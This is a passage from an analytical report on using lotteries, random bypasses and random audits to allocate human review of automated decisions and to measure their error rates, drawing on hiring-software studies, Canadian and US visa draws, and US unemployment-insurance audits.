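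The figures for agency A support Hooker. Suppose 100 of the 2,400 people face eviction, and the agency gives each of them five times everyone else's chance of a review. They then have a 71 per cent chance, and everyone else has a 14 per cent chance. On average, 29 people facing eviction get no review, while 329 people with less at stake get one. If the agency instead reviews all 100 urgent cases and draws lots for the other 300 places, everyone else's chance falls only from 14 to 13 per cent, so it is hard to see what objection they could raise.

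Vredenburgh replies that examples like Hooker's concern a single decision. She imagines a country with very few kidneys for transplant, where every hospital gives priority to the most severely ill. Someone with a moderate illness that makes life much worse will never get a kidney. If urgent cases filled all 400 of the agency's places every month, people with ordinary cases would be in the same position. The agency could then reserve a share of the places for a draw among people with ordinary cases. The size of that share is a matter of judgment, and none of these theories determines it.

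### An excuse for too few reviewers

A lottery can make a shortage of human review seem acceptable. An agency that turns away 2,000 appeals a month can say that everybody had the same chance, and stop asking why it has only 400 places. Under Vredenburgh's theory, equal chances don't excuse the shortage, because there is a duty to produce more of a good if people have claims to it and producing more isn't too costly.

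Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, doubts that hiring more reviewers would solve the problem. Automated systems make decisions on a scale that human review cannot match, and an organisation with enough people to review every decision properly would not have needed to automate. This is a good argument against promising everyone a thorough review, but it is less persuasive against reviewing a sixth of the appeals, which the agency clearly has the capacity to do.

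One advantage of a lottery over a queue is that the winners are a random sample of the people who appealed. If reviewers reverse 90 of the 400 decisions they see, the agency can estimate that they would also have reversed about 450 of the 2,000 they didn't. Newspapers and ministers can understand that figure, and it gives a rough idea of what more reviewers would achieve. Under first come, first served, the agency couldn't make this estimate with any confidence, because the cases reviewed may be unlike the rest. An agency that holds a lottery but doesn't publish the estimate is more open to the charge that it is using the lottery to avoid scrutiny.

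### Matters that should not depend on luck

People wouldn't accept a criminal court that reviewed the evidence against only one defendant in six. Hooker describes some moral reasons as side-constraints, which rule out an action altogether. If convicting an innocent person is wrong in this way, giving every defendant an equal chance of avoiding it doesn't make it acceptable. Vredenburgh similarly distinguishes claims, which other reasons can override, from rights, which they can't.

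The state owes a statutory benefit to everyone who qualifies, so the benefit isn't scarce in the way a kidney is. Only the reviewers' time is scarce, and the state decides how much of it to buy. Where the law entitles each person to a human review, as UK law does after a significant automated decision, a lottery can decide the order of the reviews but not who gets one.

An access lottery is easier to defend when the organisation owes nobody a review and what it is allocating is itself limited. An employer with ten vacancies and 3,000 automated rejections could choose 50 rejected applicants by lot and have a recruiter review their applications. A foundation could do the same with rejected grant applications. Someone who loses the draw is no worse off than if the organisation had never held it, unless a winner takes a job or grant they would otherwise have received.

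### The luck of which reviewer one gets

Luck affects human review even when everyone gets a reviewer. Clyde asks whether it makes sense for the rightness of automated decisions to depend on "the lottery of which human reviewer one gets". In the bail study, for example, it was largely luck whether a defendant came before one of the few judges who beat the algorithm.

At agency A, a wrongly refused person who appeals has a one in six chance of a review and then a 60 per cent chance that the reviewer corrects the mistake, or 10 per cent overall. If half the reviewers correct 40 per cent of mistakes and the other half correct 80 per cent, the overall chance is about 7 per cent with the first group and 13 per cent with the second. The agency would publish the odds of getting a review but probably not the odds of getting a better reviewer, which it may not have measured.

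Existing luck weakens the idea that a lottery would bring chance into a process free of it, though it doesn't justify adding more. Saunders argues that an artificial lottery can be preferable to a "natural" one if people suspect that the natural one is biased. Examples of natural lotteries include who gets through on the telephone and whose file a sympathetic official happens to open. Vredenburgh adds that when some people have stronger claims than others, natural luck will match their chances to the strength of their claims only by an extraordinary coincidence, whereas an agency can design a draw to do so.

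### Lotteries for having an application considered

Canada's programme for sponsoring parents and grandparents as immigrants is a close real-life parallel, because its lottery awards only the right to apply. Demand far exceeds the places, so the immigration department, IRCC, draws at random from a pool of people who have said they want to sponsor a relative. An official then considers the winners' applications and may refuse them.

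For 2025, the department planned to send 17,860 invitations to obtain 10,000 complete applications, according to Immigration2Canada's *Canada’s 2025 Parents and Grandparents Intake*, an article on an immigration-advice website. Many winners of such a draw evidently don't follow through, so an agency offering human reviews might also need to draw more names than it has places. About 54,000 forms were left in the pool after those invitations, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, which implies that the odds of being invited were roughly one in four.

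Those odds applied only to people who had submitted a form in 2020. Everyone else had no chance, because the department had not reopened the pool. IRCC acknowledged in its *Update on 2025 Parents and Grandparents Program* that this affects families who never had the opportunity to submit a form. A random draw can still exclude people through its entry rules, so those rules deserve as much scrutiny as the agency's random number generator.

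The United States uses a weighted draw for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) sets out the system. Employers selected in the draw may file a petition for a worker, which officials then consider. According to the law firm Foley, a worker whose offered wage is at the highest of four levels gets four entries, and one at the lowest level gets one. A large public body can therefore run a weighted access lottery. But these weights are meant to encourage employers to offer higher wages, which has little to do with the strength of anyone's claim in Broome's sense. Whoever sets the weights in a lottery for access to human reviewers could likewise use them to favour the customers who bring in the most money.

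### Do people accept the result?

One argument for lotteries is that they give losers a reason they can accept, since each had a real chance of winning. But the public has often reacted to actual lotteries with hostility. *IRCC will end Parents and Grandparents sponsorship lottery* (Smith, 2018) reported that critics widely denounced Canada's switch to random selection for parents and grandparents in 2017 as unjust. The government announced that it would return to first come, first served in 2019, but later went back to drawing lots. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, defended random selection as fair and transparent. Saunders reports that a lottery for school places in Brighton and Hove, England, also caused considerable public outcry.

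Public outcry is a poor measure of whether people accept a lottery, because those who are content with one rarely write to a newspaper about it, and some of the anger was probably about the shortage of places. Canada's return to a draw suggests that the alternative had problems too. To learn whether a lottery makes losing easier to accept, researchers would have to compare people who lost a draw with similar people who missed out because of a queue or an official's choice.

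*Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, a survey experiment on scarce ventilators, measured how often people leave a decision to chance when they could make it themselves. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients and decided which patient should get the ventilator. In the last five pairs, they could also leave the choice to a lottery with equal odds. They did so in 20.3 per cent of those pairs, though 61.6 per cent of participants chose the lottery at least once. People who rated random selection as fairer chose it more often.

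Most participants apparently preferred to judge between patients who differed, but were willing to use chance for some pairs. This is close to Piller's position and suggests that an agency could more easily defend a draw among similar cases than one among all cases. However, the participants were deciding about strangers and lost nothing themselves. Someone whose benefit has been stopped may feel differently about a one in six chance of speaking to a person.

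### Choosing the reviewers by lot

Sortition originally meant choosing decision-makers at random. An organisation could draw its reviewers this way from the public or from its own users, as courts do with jurors. Reviewers who serve only once would be more independent than employees, who may learn that their manager dislikes reversals and worry about their careers.

Several jurors can also be more reliable than one reviewer. If three jurors are each as accurate as agency A's reviewer and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will correct 65 per cent of wrong refusals and overturn fewer than 3 per cent of right ones. The break-even error rate falls from one in seven to about one in 24. With this panel, even a draw among all of agency A's refusals would reduce errors.

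A panel of three takes three times as much work as a single reviewer. If agency A's paid staff worked in threes, they could hear only 133 appeals a month and would remove about 19 errors, compared with 30 when they work alone. Panels are therefore more attractive when jurors are volunteers. Jurors' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because they all read the same file and will miss whatever it leaves out.

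In *Digital Juries*, Fan and Zhang (2020) tested the idea on social media moderation. They built two jury processes, one in which users deliberated and one in which they voted without discussion. Participants considered the juries more procedurally just than platforms' usual moderation, but disagreed about whether a jury's decision should be binding or only advisory. The participants had served as jurors, so their answers don't show how people would feel if a jury removed their posts.

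Taobao, a large Chinese shopping platform, has used juries of its users to settle disputes between buyers and sellers. The jurors are volunteers, so this is not strictly sortition, and the cases are not appeals against software. *Crowd-Judging on Two-Sided Platforms*, by Kwan, Yang and Zhang, found that jurors who were sellers were about 10 per cent more likely than buyers to vote for the seller. This bias shrank by nearly 95 per cent as jurors went from no experience to the typical amount. In simulations, the bias changed the outcome of no more than 2 per cent of cases.

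Sortition tends to produce beginners. If a platform drew new jurors for every case, they would be independent of its staff but would lack the practice that made Taobao's volunteers less partial. The platform could instead draw jurors by lot for a term of several months, or put one newcomer on each panel with two people who have served before.

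## Letting a random share past the software, and checking a random share of its decisions

An organisation can also use chance to find out what its software gets wrong, by letting a random share of cases bypass the software's screen or by auditing a random share of its decisions. Either method can give a better estimate of the error rate than appeals do, because the people in the sample did not choose to be in it.

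### The outcomes an employer never sees

The employer in the hiring example never finds out how well the woman who scored 66 would have done the job. Economists call this the selective labels problem, in which an organisation's own decisions determine which outcomes it can observe.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the software underrates people who have run their own business. The employer never hires any of them, so the records it uses to retrain the software contain no evidence that they can do the job. The software may look accurate in those records, which cover only people it rated highly.

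A random bypass supplies some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the software rejects 2,000 applicants. The employer picks 100 of them at random and interviews them alongside the people the software chose, without telling the interviewers who is who. Twelve of the 100 get hired and pass their probation. The best estimate is that 12 per cent of all the rejected applicants, or 240 people, would have done the same if the employer had interviewed them and had room for them. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 6 and 18 per cent, or 120 to 360 people.

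Whether 12 per cent is a bad result depends on how many of the people the software chose succeed. If 40 per cent of them do, the software is useful. The employer should also look at the applicants who only just passed, with scores of 70 to 74. If only 5 per cent of them succeed, the employer would do better to interview randomly chosen rejected applicants instead, and something is probably wrong with the scores.

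An employer mainly interested in near misses can let a larger share of them through, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose 200 of the rejected applicants scored 60 to 69 and the other 1,800 scored less. The employer lets through 50 from each group, and 15 of the near misses and 5 of the others succeed. The sample's success rate of 20 per cent is too high for the rejected applicants as a whole, because near misses make up half of the sample but only a tenth of those rejected. Applying each group's success rate to its full size gives an estimated 60 successes among the near misses and 180 among the others, which is again 12 per cent of all the rejected applicants.

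In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, who co-wrote a large study of hiring software, similarly suggests that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first stage to see how they fare. She would repeat this regularly because the work is probably changing faster than the algorithm.

### When every employer says no

A bypass appeals to applicants mainly because it can interrupt systemic rejection. Some philosophers and legal scholars argue that arbitrary rejection may wrong a person who is shut out everywhere, although a single arbitrary rejection does not.

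A manager who interviews only people whose surnames have an even number of letters is being foolish, but has no general duty to applicants to pursue the firm's interests efficiently. Applicants do have a complaint if the manager promised to use other criteria, or rejects people because of their race or sex, but that complaint is about the broken promise or the discrimination, not the arbitrariness.

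If a thousand managers each have a different foolish rule, someone who fails one manager's test will usually pass another's. But if they all use software with the same rule, that person may lose access to a whole area of life, such as work or credit. Such a serious harm needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide, and even a rule that helps employers choose well may not be enough to justify it.

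The first half of this argument works better for private employers and lenders than for public agencies. A benefits agency owes money to everyone who qualifies, so even one arbitrary refusal wrongs the claimant.

The same argument leads to a remedy that needs no human reviewer. For every decision, each employer could choose at random between several models that are about equally accurate. Suppose two models each find nine of the ten good candidates for a job, but one always misses Ana and the other always misses Ben. If all employers use the model that misses Ana, she never gets an interview. If each employer tosses a coin to choose the model, Ana and Ben can both expect an interview from about half the employers, and the employers lose no accuracy.

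This doesn't help someone every model rejects, perhaps because people like them are missing from all the models' training data. A random bypass gives that person a chance too, but it also requires the employer to interview people who can't do the job.

### Evidence from 156 employers

The best evidence on systemic rejection comes from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for many large employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

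Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 people already doing that job from that of random people in its database. On average, 41.8 per cent of applications did not get the model's recommendation. The researchers did not see the employers' final decisions, but they treat these applications as rejected because employers were very unlikely to consider those applicants further.

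The software rejected 10 per cent of people who applied for four positions from all four, and 4 per cent of those who applied for ten from all ten. As a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, about 3 per cent of people would be rejected from all four positions and about one in 6,000 from all ten. The researchers' own comparison, which uses the actual rejection rate at each position, also found significantly more systemic rejection than chance would produce.

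The 4 per cent is only about 20 people, because just 522 applicants applied for exactly ten positions. Most applicants, 84 per cent, applied for just one. But the data cover only jobs that used pymetrics, and many of these people were probably also applying elsewhere.

Part of the explanation may be that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Someone who played badly because they were tired or had a poor internet connection could carry that result from one employer to the next. Different companies also shared 42 of the models, although few applicants were scored by the same model twice.

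Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections in that experiment followed the pattern that independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra systemic rejection at pymetrics may be distinctive to having one company assess everyone.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier experiment designed its fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive to employers, whereas real applicants differ in ability. A weak applicant might fail at ten firms even if ten recruiters assessed them independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so they can't tell how many of the systemic rejections were mistakes.

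To test whether some people would fail every model, they had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 people. Each person received recommendations from at least 52 models. By the software's standards, nobody in the sample was unsuitable for every job, but people don't apply for hundreds of jobs in unrelated fields.

The researchers therefore ran a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only for jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had actually applied for. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1 per cent, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent. A recommendation only means that a recruiter will consider the applicant.

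### A 5 per cent bypass at ten employers

Suppose ten employers use software that always rejects the same woman, and each independently interviews a random 5 per cent of the people its software rejects. Her chance of missing out at all ten is 60 per cent (0.95 to the power of 10), so she has a 40 per cent chance of at least one interview, compared with none before. With 20 employers, her chance rises to 64 per cent.

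Her chance of getting a job is lower than her chance of getting an interview. If she has the same 12 per cent chance of success at an interview as other rejected applicants, ten applications give her only about a 6 per cent chance of at least one job. If the software's assessment of her is badly wrong and she would succeed at 60 per cent of interviews, that chance is 26 per cent. The bypass is therefore most helpful to applicants whose assessments were most wrong, and nobody has to identify them beforehand.

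The 40 per cent figure depends on the draws being independent. If the software company made a single draw for each applicant and used it for every employer, the woman would have a 5 per cent chance of ten interviews and a 95 per cent chance of none. This could happen by accident, for example if the company calculated the draw from her identification number. Each employer would still see 5 per cent of rejected applicants, as intended, and might not notice the problem. Ordinary code should make the draw rather than an AI model. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari found in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) that AI models are poor at picking cases at random.

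### Looking for promising unknowns

Choosing rejected applicants at random is an inefficient way to find good ones, because the software was right to reject most of them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested an algorithm that gives more interviews to people it has little data on.

Like a standard algorithm, an exploring algorithm estimates how likely the firm is to hire each applicant after an interview. It then adds a bonus, which is larger the more uncertain the estimate is. Suppose it gives a finance graduate a 30 per cent chance, plus or minus 3 points, because it has data on hundreds of similar people. It gives a former army engineer a 25 per cent chance, plus or minus 15 points, because it has data on only a few. A standard algorithm would rank the graduate higher, but the exploring algorithm compares the top of each range, 33 and 40 per cent, and ranks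 the engineer higher.

The result of the engineer's interview then goes into the data. As the algorithm gathers more results for similar people, its uncertainty about them shrinks and so does their bonus. If they do badly, it stops choosing them.

Li and colleagues used records of 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. The company's recruiters had rejected 95 per cent of applicants after reading their résumés. The researchers estimated what would have happened if either algorithm had chosen the same number of people to interview.

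| Who picks the interviewees | Share of interviewees the company hires | Share of interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms did much better than the recruiters at picking people the company would hire. The standard one more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, while the exploring one raised it to nearly twice their 13 per cent share of applicants. The exploring algorithm chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did even when it had no data on race, ethnicity or gender. With it, the company would make five fewer hires per 100 interviews than with the standard algorithm, but would select a more diverse group and learn more about unfamiliar applicants.

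These are estimates from old records, and Li and colleagues also faced the selective labels problem. They could not see how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done in an interview, so they estimated it from similar applicants who were interviewed. This works only if the recruiters weren't using relevant information that was missing from the data.

The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which allowed a partial check of the estimates. If recruiters could spot talent that the data missed, those who let fewer people through should have picked better candidates. They did not, which supports the estimates.

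A live trial would be more convincing and could follow people after they were hired. "Success" in the study mainly means the company chose to hire someone. The limited data on later job performance looked encouraging for both algorithms, but an algorithm that learns from interviewers' decisions could learn their prejudices too. Li and colleagues found no reports of companies already using this type of algorithm to hire.

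Exploration can't fully replace a random bypass. It gives little or no bonus to someone the software is confident about, even if the software is wrong. Nor does it directly measure how many good applicants the software rejects, because the people it picks are not typical of the rest. If ten employers used the same exploring algorithm with the same data, it would tend to pick the same people for all of them. An employer could fill most of its exploratory interviews with the algorithm's picks and the others by lot. If it drew 20 people a month at random, it would need five months to collect the sample of 100 in the earlier example.

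### Random audits of unemployment claims

A random audit checks decisions without letting anyone through. An auditor who reads a rejected job application can tell whether the software misread it, but can only guess how the applicant would have performed. The law defines who qualifies for a benefit, so an investigator with enough facts can often establish whether the decision on a claim was right. Audits are therefore especially useful for benefits, where there may also be no later stage to catch someone let through by mistake.

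The US unemployment insurance system has audited random samples of payments since 1988 and of denials since 2001, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet*. States draw new samples every week, and investigators recheck each sampled claim, gathering information from claimants, employers and others. The audits cover the whole system, so they do not measure the accuracy of software alone.

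The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets the sample sizes. Most states must check 480 payments a year, and the ten smallest must check 360. Every state must also check 150 denials of each of three types. In a monetary denial, the state finds that the person earned too little to qualify. A separation denial concerns why they left their job, and a nonseparation denial covers other matters, such as whether they are looking for work.

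In *Workers Denied*, a brief from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, O'Rourke (2025) reports that between 9 and 19 per cent of denials were improper over the past ten years. In 2023, 11.26 per cent of monetary denials were improper nationally, compared with 25.58 per cent in California and 34.81 per cent in Georgia.

The audits also help identify the cause of errors. In Georgia, incorrect wage records accounted for 98 per cent of the errors in monetary denials. The state could correct far more cases by improving those records than by reviewing denials one at a time.

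California's results show why auditors need to define an error carefully. 97 per cent of the state's monetary denials contained some error, but only about a quarter were improper. Most of the errors concerned the procedure for considering a claimant's more recent earnings, and the claimant often would not have qualified anyway.

Audits of payments find wrongful approvals, which appeals almost never do. The U.S. Department of Labor estimated the national rate of improper payments at 14.41 per cent in the 2024 reporting period. That rate is a share of the money paid, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of denials that were improper.

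An audit can reveal mistakes only in the kinds of decisions it samples. Michigan was taking part in this programme when MiDAS was issuing fraud findings against people. The programme samples payments and denials but has no separate sample of fraud findings, so it was not designed to measure how often those findings were wrong.

### What happens to everyone outside the sample

States issued about 1.43 million monetary denials in 2023 and audited 7,469 of them, or about one in 190. At the national error rate, about 161,000 of the denials were improper. Some of the people improperly denied had already won an appeal or received a correction, but the audit provided no direct remedy for nearly all the others.

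Even being in the audited sample doesn't guarantee a correction. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the state may send the missing money to someone it wrongly denied, but it may also let the decision stand because of rules that make decisions final. An organisation that designs its own audit could avoid this by letting auditors reopen any case they find to be wrong.

The larger benefit comes if the organisation uses the results to look for everyone affected by the same fault, as with the misread payslips. If it only publishes the error rate, people outside the sample still have to appeal.

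### How many cases to check

For a simple random sample of n cases from a much larger number, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of cases with an error. The table uses an error rate of 12 per cent.

| Cases checked | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 |
| 400 | 3.2 |
| 1,600 | 1.6 |
| 6,400 | 0.8 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so a state with a million denials does not need a much larger sample than one with 25,000. In a sample report from the U.S. Department of Labor, auditors in a state with 24,304 monetary denials completed 128 cases and estimated that 11.55 per cent of denials were improper, plus or minus 5.95 points.

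Such a sample is good enough to show that Georgia has a serious problem, because the state's figure is three times the national one. It would not show whether a new version of the software had cut the error rate from 12 to 10 per cent. It also becomes unreliable when analysts divide it into small groups. One category in Georgia's results has an improper denial rate of 33.63 per cent, which comes from two cases.

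Yet an organisation often needs results for smaller groups. Across all positions, pymetrics' software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. That passes the test in US guidelines, which treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination if the difference is also statistically significant. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants.

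An audit of a hundred decisions spread over many jobs would probably miss such a pattern. The organisation could instead sample more heavily from the groups or jobs it is worried about, then weight the results as in the near-miss example.

### When the auditor is wrong

A larger sample does not correct for auditors' mistakes. Suppose the auditor is the reviewer from the earlier break-even example, who recognises 60 per cent of wrong decisions and marks 10 per cent of right ones as wrong. The table shows what this auditor would report for every 1,000 decisions.

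| Decisions that are really wrong | Wrong decisions recognised | Right decisions marked as wrong | Errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| 120 | 72 | 88 | 160 |
| 300 | 180 | 70 | 250 |

The auditor makes good software look much worse than it is and bad software look somewhat better. Software that errs in 2 per cent of cases appears to err in 11 per cent. A manager might then replace it with something less accurate.

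With e, f and b as in the break-even condition, the reported error rate is e × f + (1 − e) × b. If the organisation knows f and b, it can work backwards:

e = (reported rate − b) / (f − b).

For a reported rate of 16 per cent, this gives (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 12 per cent, which is correct. But the answer depends heavily on b. If the organisation believes that auditors wrongly mark only 5 per cent of right decisions, the formula gives 20 per cent.

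To estimate f and b, the organisation can include some cases in the audit whose right answer it already knows. It can also give the same cases to two kinds of auditor. The *Denied Claims Accuracy Pilot Project Follow-Up Report* (2000) describes a trial in which about 100 unemployment denials in each of five states went through both an intensive field audit and a separate quality review. If the two auditors disagree about a case, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because both may make the same mistake.

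Auditors do better with more evidence, so the unemployment investigators, who conduct interviews, should be more reliable than someone who only rereads the file. New evidence can also change what the error rate measures. If an employer sends the correct wage records after a claim is denied, the denial was wrong, but the software may have applied the rules correctly to the information it had. An agency should record software errors separately from errors caused by missing records, because better software will not fix the latter.

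The scope of an audit also matters. Unemployment investigators check only the grounds the state gave for a denial. If the state denied someone benefits for leaving a job without good cause, and the investigator finds that the cause was good, the investigator does not then check whether the person had earned enough to qualify. The number of improper denials may therefore be higher than the number of people who should have received money.

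### Costs, consent and what to tell people

In the example of 2,000 rejected applicants, letting 100 through adds 100 interviews. If these are fifteen-minute telephone calls, they take 25 hours of a recruiter's time. If each lasts half a day, they take 50 working days, and the employer might prefer to let fewer applicants through.

An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to turn away other people to make room for those let past the software. Suppose it turns away the 100 lowest-scoring people the software selected, 15 of whom would have succeeded. The bypass produces 12 successful hires, so the employer ends up with three fewer successful hires but learns how applicants the software rejected perform. The people it turned away lost their interviews because of a random draw, and they may reasonably resent that.

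A lender can find out whether the applicants its software rejects would have repaid only by giving real loans to people the software expects to default. If they do default, the lender loses money and they end up with debts and worse credit records. Where a mistake could injure people, as in approving pilots, letting applicants bypass the software at random is acceptable only if a reliable later check comes before anyone is at risk.

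Audits disrupt fewer people, but they can still do harm. Someone whose claim the state has already paid may have to answer questions about it again, and the investigation can end with a demand for repayment. If people could refuse, those with something to hide would probably refuse most often, and the measured error rate would be too low. This is a good reason to make audits compulsory, but the organisation should then tell people this when they apply.

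Consent is less of a problem when applicants who bypass the software get the interview they applied for. But an employer that plans to learn from these interviews should be willing to act on what it learns. If it finds that 240 of its rejected applicants would probably have succeeded and leaves the software unchanged, it has used their applications for research that benefits nobody.

The employer can tell all applicants in advance that it lets through a random share of the people its software rejects. Telling interviewers or applicants before an interview that the applicant was let through at random is harder, because interviewers may not take the applicant seriously, and applicants may lose confidence or not turn up. The 12 per cent success rate would then partly measure the effect of telling people.

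But an applicant who has to give up a day's pay has good reason to want to know whether her chance is 12 per cent or 40. The employer could keep the information from interviewers, pay the expenses of everyone it interviews, and tell applicants how they were selected once it has made its decision. A lender, however, should tell borrowers before they sign if its software predicts that they will default.

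## Drawing lots among borderline cases

A partial lottery is limited to cases near the cut-off, between the clear acceptances and the clear rejections, whereas a random bypass gives some chance to everyone the software rejects, however low their score.

Selective automation would send the same close calls to people. But if neither software nor a reviewer can reliably rank near-equal applicants, human review achieves little, and a draw takes less work. Research funders already use partial lotteries, but for decisions made by software, researchers have only proposed them and tested them in simulations.

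### How the draw works

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) starts from Broome's argument that everyone with a claim to a resource should get a chance at it. One of its procedures leaves people with the strongest and weakest claims out of the lottery, to address Hooker's objection about very unequal claims.

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 interview places. The employer accepts the top 10, holds a draw among the next 20 for the remaining 10 places, and rejects the other 70. If it had taken the top 20, the applicant ranked 20th would have got a place and the one ranked 21st would not. In the draw, each has a chance of about one in two.

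The draw can also give people with higher scores a better chance. It picks one person per round, and each person's chance in that round is their score divided by the sum of the scores still in the draw. Suppose two places are left for three people, who scored 80, 70 and 50. Their scores add up to 200, so their chances in the next round are 40, 35 and 25 per cent. If the person with 80 wins, the other two have chances of 58 and 42 per cent in the last round. Over both rounds, the three people's chances of getting a place are about 75, 70 and 55 per cent.

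Weighting makes little difference when scores are close together. If the 20 people in the employer's draw have scores spread evenly from 60 to 75, the highest scorer has about a 54 per cent chance of a place and the lowest about 46 per cent.

### Drawing where the software is unsure

Jain and colleagues also tested two lotteries based on other signs of uncertainty, because a score near the cut-off is not necessarily uncertain.

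One method uses disagreement between retrained models to identify borderline cases. The organisation trains the same kind of model 11 times, each time on a random half of the past data. Applicants ranked in the top 20 by all 11 models get a place. Those ranked there by only some of the models enter a draw for the remaining places, weighted by the share of models that chose them. An applicant chosen by eight models therefore has four times the weight of one chosen by two.

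Retraining can't reveal every mistake. In Swiss unemployment records, Jain and colleagues found one person who avoided long-term unemployment even though every retrained model predicted a high risk of it. Another stayed unemployed despite a very low predicted risk. Both were outliers, with few similar people in the training data.

The other draw is for such outliers. Suppose the software flags 20 of the 100 applicants as unlike its training data, and only one of them ranks in the top 20. That person's place then goes into an equal draw among all 20 outliers, so their chance of getting it falls from 100 to 5 per cent. This would be hard to justify to them if a recruiter could have read their application instead.

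### What the simulations found

The Swiss records date from 2003 and cover 78,294 people who received no employment assistance, 44 per cent of whom stayed unemployed for at least a year. Jain and colleagues imagined a programme with places for a quarter of these people, meant for those who would otherwise be unemployed that long. The table shows how many of the people selected did stay unemployed for at least a year. In each row, both draws allocate the same share of places by lot.

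| Type of model | Places allocated by lot | Top scores only | Draw based on retrained models | Draw near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

With the random forest, the programme could allocate a third of its places by lot and lose only 0.2 percentage points. The predictions were not very accurate, so people on either side of the cut-off differed little. But the draw based on retrained models isn't always better than a draw near the cut-off. With decision trees and places for only 10 per cent of people, it selected 64.6 per cent correctly, compared with 68.3 per cent for the draw near the cut-off.

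A draw can also reduce systemic rejection. Suppose three employers rank the same 100 applicants identically and each has 20 interview places. Without a lottery, all three reject the same 80 people. Suppose instead that each employer accepts the top 10 and holds its own draw for the other 10 places among the next 20 people. All three still reject the bottom 70, but only two or three of the 20 are likely to lose all three draws, so the number rejected everywhere falls to about 73. If each draw covered the next 60 people instead, that number would fall to about 65, but the employers would interview more people with low scores.

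Jain and colleagues simulated this trade-off with 1,000 people, averaging the results over 1,000 runs. People's true claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed a normal distribution, so most were middling. Each decider saw these claims with a small random error (a standard deviation of 0.025) and selected 25 per cent of the people. Expected utility was the share of selected people who would turn out to be good choices. With more than two deciders, accepting a 2 per cent loss in expected utility reduced the rate of systemic rejection by more than 20 per cent, when the draw used the mix of places and people that reduced systemic rejection most for that loss.

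The simulation assumes that a person's claim equals their chance of being a good choice, and that the deciders' errors are small and independent. If the deciders all use software with the same serious fault, a wrongly low score can keep someone out of every draw. Everyone in the simulation also applies to every decider, whereas most people in the pymetrics study applied for only one position that used pymetrics software.

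### Why inconsistent reviewers are not a substitute

Recruiters often disagree, but their disagreement is not an adequate substitute for a lottery. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that judges disagree about the same case and even depart from their own earlier decisions. However, this variation does not distribute chances according to people's claims, and social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups.

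For example, ten recruiters might all mark down applicants with a certain accent, some by a little and some by a lot, so an applicant with that accent is at a disadvantage whichever recruiter she gets. In a draw, she has the same chance as anyone else with her score. The draw does not help if the score reflects the prejudice.

### How one review score can change the odds

In the draw among 100 applicants, a small difference in score can still matter a great deal at two boundaries. The applicant ranked 10th is certain of a place, while the one ranked 11th has about a one in two chance. The 30th has that same chance, and the 31st has none.

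Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, give an example with eight research proposals and two grants. The best proposal gets one grant, and a lottery between the next two decides the other. Then one reviewer raises the fourth-best proposal's score by a point, which puts it in the lottery. Its chance of a grant jumps from zero to one in three. The other two proposals' chances drop from one in two to one in three, though their scores haven't changed.

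Goldberg and colleagues measured this effect in two lottery designs. Under the Swiss National Science Foundation's rule, each proposal gets a quality estimate with a range of uncertainty. The funding line is the estimate for the last proposal the budget would cover. Proposals with ranges entirely above the line get funding, those with ranges entirely below it do not, and the rest enter a draw with equal chances.

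The same researchers proposed the other design, MERIT, in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). It uses similar ranges but sets the odds to protect against the worst case. When two proposals with overlapping ranges compete for one grant, always choosing the first would be wrong every time if the second is better, whereas tossing a coin selects the better one half the time, whichever it is.

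The researchers used review scores from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and from Swiss grant proposals. With places for 10 per cent of candidates, they searched for the one-point change in a single review that caused the largest total shift in the candidates' chances. The table shows how much that change altered the chance of the candidate it affected most.

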